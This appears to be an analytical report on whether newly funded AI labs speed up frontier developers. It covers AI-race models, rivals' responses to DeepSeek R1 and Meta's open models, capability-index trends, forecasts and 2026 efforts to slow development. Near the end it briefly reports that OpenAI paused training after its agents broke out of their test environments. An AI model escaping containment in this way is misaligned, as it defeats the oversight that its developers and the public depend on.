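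They measured competition by profit margins, so the result doesn't directly describe what happens when another company enters. In their model, the follower also copies automatically whenever the leader advances, so the gap never exceeds one step. The leader therefore has no reason to do research while it is ahead, which is plainly untrue of OpenAI or Anthropic.

A large enough lead can remove the effect of entry. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, reviews races in which a firm is certain to succeed once its total research passes a threshold. A leader with a big enough head start cannot lose such a race, so it can ignore entrants that are far behind. When discovery is uncertain, a follower can catch up or overtake, so the leader has more reason to watch it. Gilbert concludes that no single prediction from economic theory holds under all of these conditions.

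An established company may also move slowly because a new product would replace one that already makes money. Google had turned down Shazeer and De Freitas's chatbot, but it hurried to launch one after OpenAI, which had no search business to protect, released ChatGPT in November 2022. A start-up can therefore push an established company to act faster, though OpenAI did so with a product that millions of people wanted.

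### More teams and less caution

Companies can also go faster by taking less care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model this choice for teams racing to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1.
2. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins.
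3. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.
4. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

If nobody knows anyone's capability, each team chooses s = μ ÷ (e × n), where n is the number of teams, or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ at 2 and e at 1, adding a fourth team changes the risk of disaster as follows:

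| What teams know | Risk with three teams | Risk with four teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 50% | 60% |
| Every team's capability | 53% | 61% |

The percentages depend on the chosen values of μ and e and don't measure the actual danger from AI. When teams know only their own capability, an extra team can reduce the risk, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With e at 1, though, adding a fourth team to three reduces the risk only when μ is above about 7.6, where the risk is already under 2 percent.

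In the last row, the winner's caution depends only on its lead over the second team, so adding a fourth team that everyone knows is well behind the second would not change it. The risk rises in the table because the new team's capability in the model is random and may put it close to the top. The model therefore predicts that a newcomer such as AMI Labs would have much less effect than the general finding that more teams increase risk suggests.

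Later work has changed the assumption about who a disaster would harm. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model harms all companies equally. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that when the harm is shared, companies may race however large the possible catastrophe is. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, a developer that skips safety work moves faster but bears the risk itself, which gives it a reason to be careful. AI companies face both kinds of risk. A product that harms its users can ruin the company that sells it, and a larger disaster would also harm people beyond that company's customers.

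Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that cuts in safety spending could continue until winning is barely worthwhile. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that the competitors who cut corners are the ones who are losing. If that holds outside an experiment, a struggling newcomer's own conduct may be more dangerous than the pressure it puts on the leaders.

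### How rivals reacted to DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek's R1 is the best test of how established companies respond, because it was close to the leaders' models and few people expected it. DeepSeek's parent, the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, paid for its work, and DeepSeek had not raised large rounds from investors. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before answering, four months after OpenAI previewed o1, its first model of this kind. R1 scored about as well as o1 on DeepSeek's tests of mathematics and coding. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, compared with OpenAI's $60 for o1.

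A week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called R1 impressive and said that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". But much of what followed was already under way.

| Company | What it did after R1 | What it had already planned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Released the o3-mini reasoning model on 31 January, including to free users | Altman had said on 17 January that o3-mini would come in about two weeks |
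| OpenAI | Priced o3-mini 63 percent below o1-mini, at $4.40 per million output tokens | It had presented o3-mini as a low-cost model in December |
| OpenAI | Showed users more of o3-mini's reasoning in February, and released open-weight models in August | It had announced neither before R1 |
| Google | Made Gemini 2.0 Flash generally available on 5 February | It had promised this for January |
| Meta | Released Llama 4 in April | It had promised the first Llama 4 models for early 2025 |

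The release dates are weak evidence that OpenAI and Google responded to R1. OpenAI may have brought o3-mini forward by a few days, and Google missed its own schedule. Altman announced on 23 January that free users would get o3-mini, and R1, which was free to use, may have influenced that decision.

The evidence on prices is mixed. Google charged $0.40 per million output tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash, already far less than DeepSeek charged for R1, although Flash was not a comparable reasoning model. Anthropic kept the price of its next Sonnet model at $15. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that DeepSeek's low costs fit the industry's usual progress. He also called for stricter controls on exporting chips to China. Seeking such controls can be a competitive response, since they could limit a rival's supply of chips.

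OpenAI's shift toward openness is the change most likely to have been a response to DeepSeek's R1. Eleven days after R1 came out, Altman told users on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, though he said changing this was not its top priority. That August, OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since 2019, but kept its best models closed. Meta seems to have responded mainly by studying R1's methods. The month R1 came out, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta hoped to use some of DeepSeek's advances in its own systems.

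DeepSeek had an even clearer effect on prices in China. In May 2024 it introduced an earlier model, V2, at a very low price. Within weeks Alibaba had cut the price of one model by 97 percent, and Baidu had made two of its models free. These were large companies selling similar products, and Aghion and colleagues predict that such closely matched competitors will react strongly.

No newcomer's funding round has drawn a comparable response in prices or releases. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab raised billions, but rivals mostly responded by trying to hire their staff. Established companies seem to react to strong models offered at low prices, regardless of who funded them.

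### Grok, and Meta's return to open models

The evidence is much weaker for Grok. xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, and both Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within ten days. But Altman had said five days before Grok 3's release that GPT-4.5 would come within weeks, and training a large model takes longer than ten days.

The summer of 2026 was similar. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Grok 4.5 came out one day before Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, and that OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 models to the public the same day as Muse Spark 1.1. Grok 4.5's selling point was its low cost per task, and Meta also charged less than its competitors. Companies can move a launch by a few days to avoid being overshadowed without developing the model any faster. With so many companies releasing models, it is impossible to tell from the dates who was responding to whom. Anthropic's and Google's most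 visible reaction to xAI was to rent its chips.

On 15 October 2026, one day before Reflection released Beam, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) makes a claim that Reflection would have liked to make the next day. The timing looks like a response, but the plan was much older:

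- **6 April:** Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Meta plans to release open versions of its new models eventually.
- **8 April:** Meta launches Muse Spark as a closed model, which *Life After Llama* describes as a move away from its earlier open-weight strategy.
- **10 August:** Meta releases a smaller open model and promises a version of Muse Spark "in the coming weeks", according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026).
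- **5 October:** Reflection previews Beam.
- **15 October:** Meta releases Muse Spark Open.

Beam can't be the reason for Meta's decision, although it may have affected the exact day. Reflection could equally have chosen its own date to benefit from the attention. Meta seemed more concerned about China. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, Nolan (2026) reports Zuckerberg's complaint that American restrictions helped foreign laboratories. Meta also kept its newest work closed. Three days before releasing Muse Spark Open, it announced two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, according to The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition*.

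Meta's release still made Reflection's position harder. Marshall found four providers selling access to Muse Spark Open on its first day, at $4.25 per million output tokens, before Reflection had set a price for Beam. Meta's licence is stricter, however, because a company with more than $20 million in revenue needs a separate agreement to sell access to the model.

In theory, the threat of entry can make an established developer either more open or less. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a developer whose customers gradually learn to adapt its model to their needs. Publishing more about the model helps customers learn, but also makes it easier for them to switch to an entrant. If customers learn little that ties them to the model, the developer opens it fully, charges a high fee and accepts that they will leave. If they learn more, it restricts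 openness to keep them. If they learn a great deal, it becomes more open again and charges a low fee to build up their experience. Meta closed its main model in April and opened a version in October, and some part of the theory would fit these decisions whatever Meta's reasons for them.

### The pace at the frontier

The overall pace of progress might show effects of newcomers on the leaders that no single release reveals. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set every record on it from 2023 to September 2026. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

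In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90 percent faster than before. A later estimate is 14 points a year since September 2024, and the rate calculated from the scores for GPT-5 and Astra is about 16. The pace therefore changed little while newcomers' funding multiplied. The earlier acceleration came before most of that funding, so newcomers' money can't have caused it. Models that reason at length, beginning with o1, are a more likely explanation.

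The comparison rules out a very large effect, such as a doubling of the pace, but it could easily miss a smaller one. If newcomers had sped up progress by 10 percent, the index would have gained about 1.5 points more a year, and GPT-6 Astra's score would have come only about a month earlier. Epoch AI's estimates of the trend differ by about that much.

Most of what the recent funding for neolabs pays for has yet to appear. Well over half of the neolab funding Radical Ventures counts arrived in the two quarters before its June 2026 report, and Thinking Machines Lab took 17 months to release its first large model.

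No one knows what would have happened without the newcomers, either. The leaders' own spending grew enormously in the same years, and if each further point on the index is harder to gain, they may have needed all of that spending to keep a steady pace. Newcomers could have slowed the leaders by taking chips and researchers, or helped them by renting out chips and publishing methods. The index could have risen steadily in either case, or if both happened at once.

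### Do newcomers arrive too late?

FutureSearch has forecast when six newcomers will first have a frontier model. It defines this as a model that ranks in the top five on a recognised index or, if the company releases nothing, one that independent experts judge to be of that class.

| Company | Median forecast | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
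| Reflection AI | October 2031 | June 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines Lab | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | October 2036 | August 2029 to never |
| Discovery Loop | January 2038 | June 2029 to never |
| AMI Labs | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

FutureSearch argues that these dates are too late to matter. It expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any of the six has anything serious, partly because AI will increasingly do the research that improves AI. On this view, investors in newcomers are betting that language models will stop improving, or that AI will take another decade or more to change the world.

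The argument fits AMI Labs much better than Safe Superintelligence. FutureSearch expects superhuman AI around 2031, and three of its six medians fall within a year of that date. Its ranges seem to run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and all six begin before the end of September 2030, so each company has at least about a 10 percent chance of a frontier model by then. If those chances were independent, the chance that at least one company succeeds would be at least 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 percent. The true figure is probably lower because the companies share investors, suppliers, and some assumptions, but it is still too high to dismiss the whole group.

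Investors answer that newcomers use different methods, so today's gap in chips and money is a weak predictor of who will win. If LeCun is right about language models, the leaders are ahead in the wrong approach. FutureSearch accepts that its measure is poorly suited to companies like his, because a leaderboard for text models would not reflect the success of a world model.

A newcomer could also affect the pace without having a frontier model. FutureSearch wonders whether Discovery Loop would use automated research to build powerful AI or sell it to a company that will. If Discovery Loop sold a tool that made Anthropic's researchers much faster, it would affect the pace more than most companies that try to build frontier models.

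### Agreeing to slow down

In September 2026 several AI companies discussed slowing down together. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

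In Armstrong and colleagues' model, an extra team makes such an agreement more valuable. With the values used above and no information about capabilities, each of three teams expects a payoff of 0.22 if they race and 0.33 if all take full precautions. With four teams, taking full precautions doubles each team's expected payoff from 0.125 to 0.25.

Each additional company also makes an agreement to pause harder to keep. If each company independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is 73 percent with three companies but only 53 percent with six. A company outside the agreement could use the pause to catch up. The best open-weight models are only about four months behind the leaders, so a pause longer than that could erase the leaders' advantage over companies that hadn't joined. But followers might slow down too, since they would have no new leading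 model to imitate or distil.

Recent theory supports some of these worries. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding that when more companies divide a fixed pool of resources, the industry spends a larger share of it on speed. It also cites Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to keep to an agreed pace. Armstrong and colleagues find that more information raises the danger, but the teams in their model can't make agreements, so learning that a rival is close only encourages them to cut corners. Companies that have agreed to slow down need to know whether the others are doing so. Safe Superintelligence, which releases almost nothing, would be especially hard to check without evaluators inside the company.

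On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press describes it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these measures limits how fast a company develops AI, so the signatures are poor evidence that the companies would keep to an agreed pace. Of the newcomers described here, only xAI signed, leaving out Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection, Safe Superintelligence and every Chinese developer.

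Newcomers do not seem to have been the main obstacle to a slowdown in 2026. The public doubts came from Zuckerberg and from Trump, who vowed never to "stifle" AI, while Musk, the founder of xAI, supported Amodei. Musk's support may not mean much, because SpaceX later announced large new data centres in November. A company that is behind also has a reason to want the leaders to slow down.

OpenAI also showed that a leader can pause without an agreement. It paused some of its training in August and again in September after its agents broke out of their test environments, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic, Google and dozens of newcomers were still competing with it at the time. A pause of a few weeks after an accident is much easier than a long one, though, because the company loses less time to its competitors and has a problem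 of its own to fix.

An agreement on pace might not need every newcomer to sign it if it covered computing capacity. Reflection rents from SpaceX, Ineffable depends on Google Cloud, and Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence are waiting for Nvidia's systems. SpaceX, Google and Nvidia could limit the size of training runs on the chips they supply, and all three signed the White House accord (SpaceX through xAI). But they earn money from those chips, and Nvidia owns shares in many of the companies it would have to restrain. Such limits would also miss smaller projects, such as Beam's main training run, which needed so few chips that many cloud companies could have supplied them.
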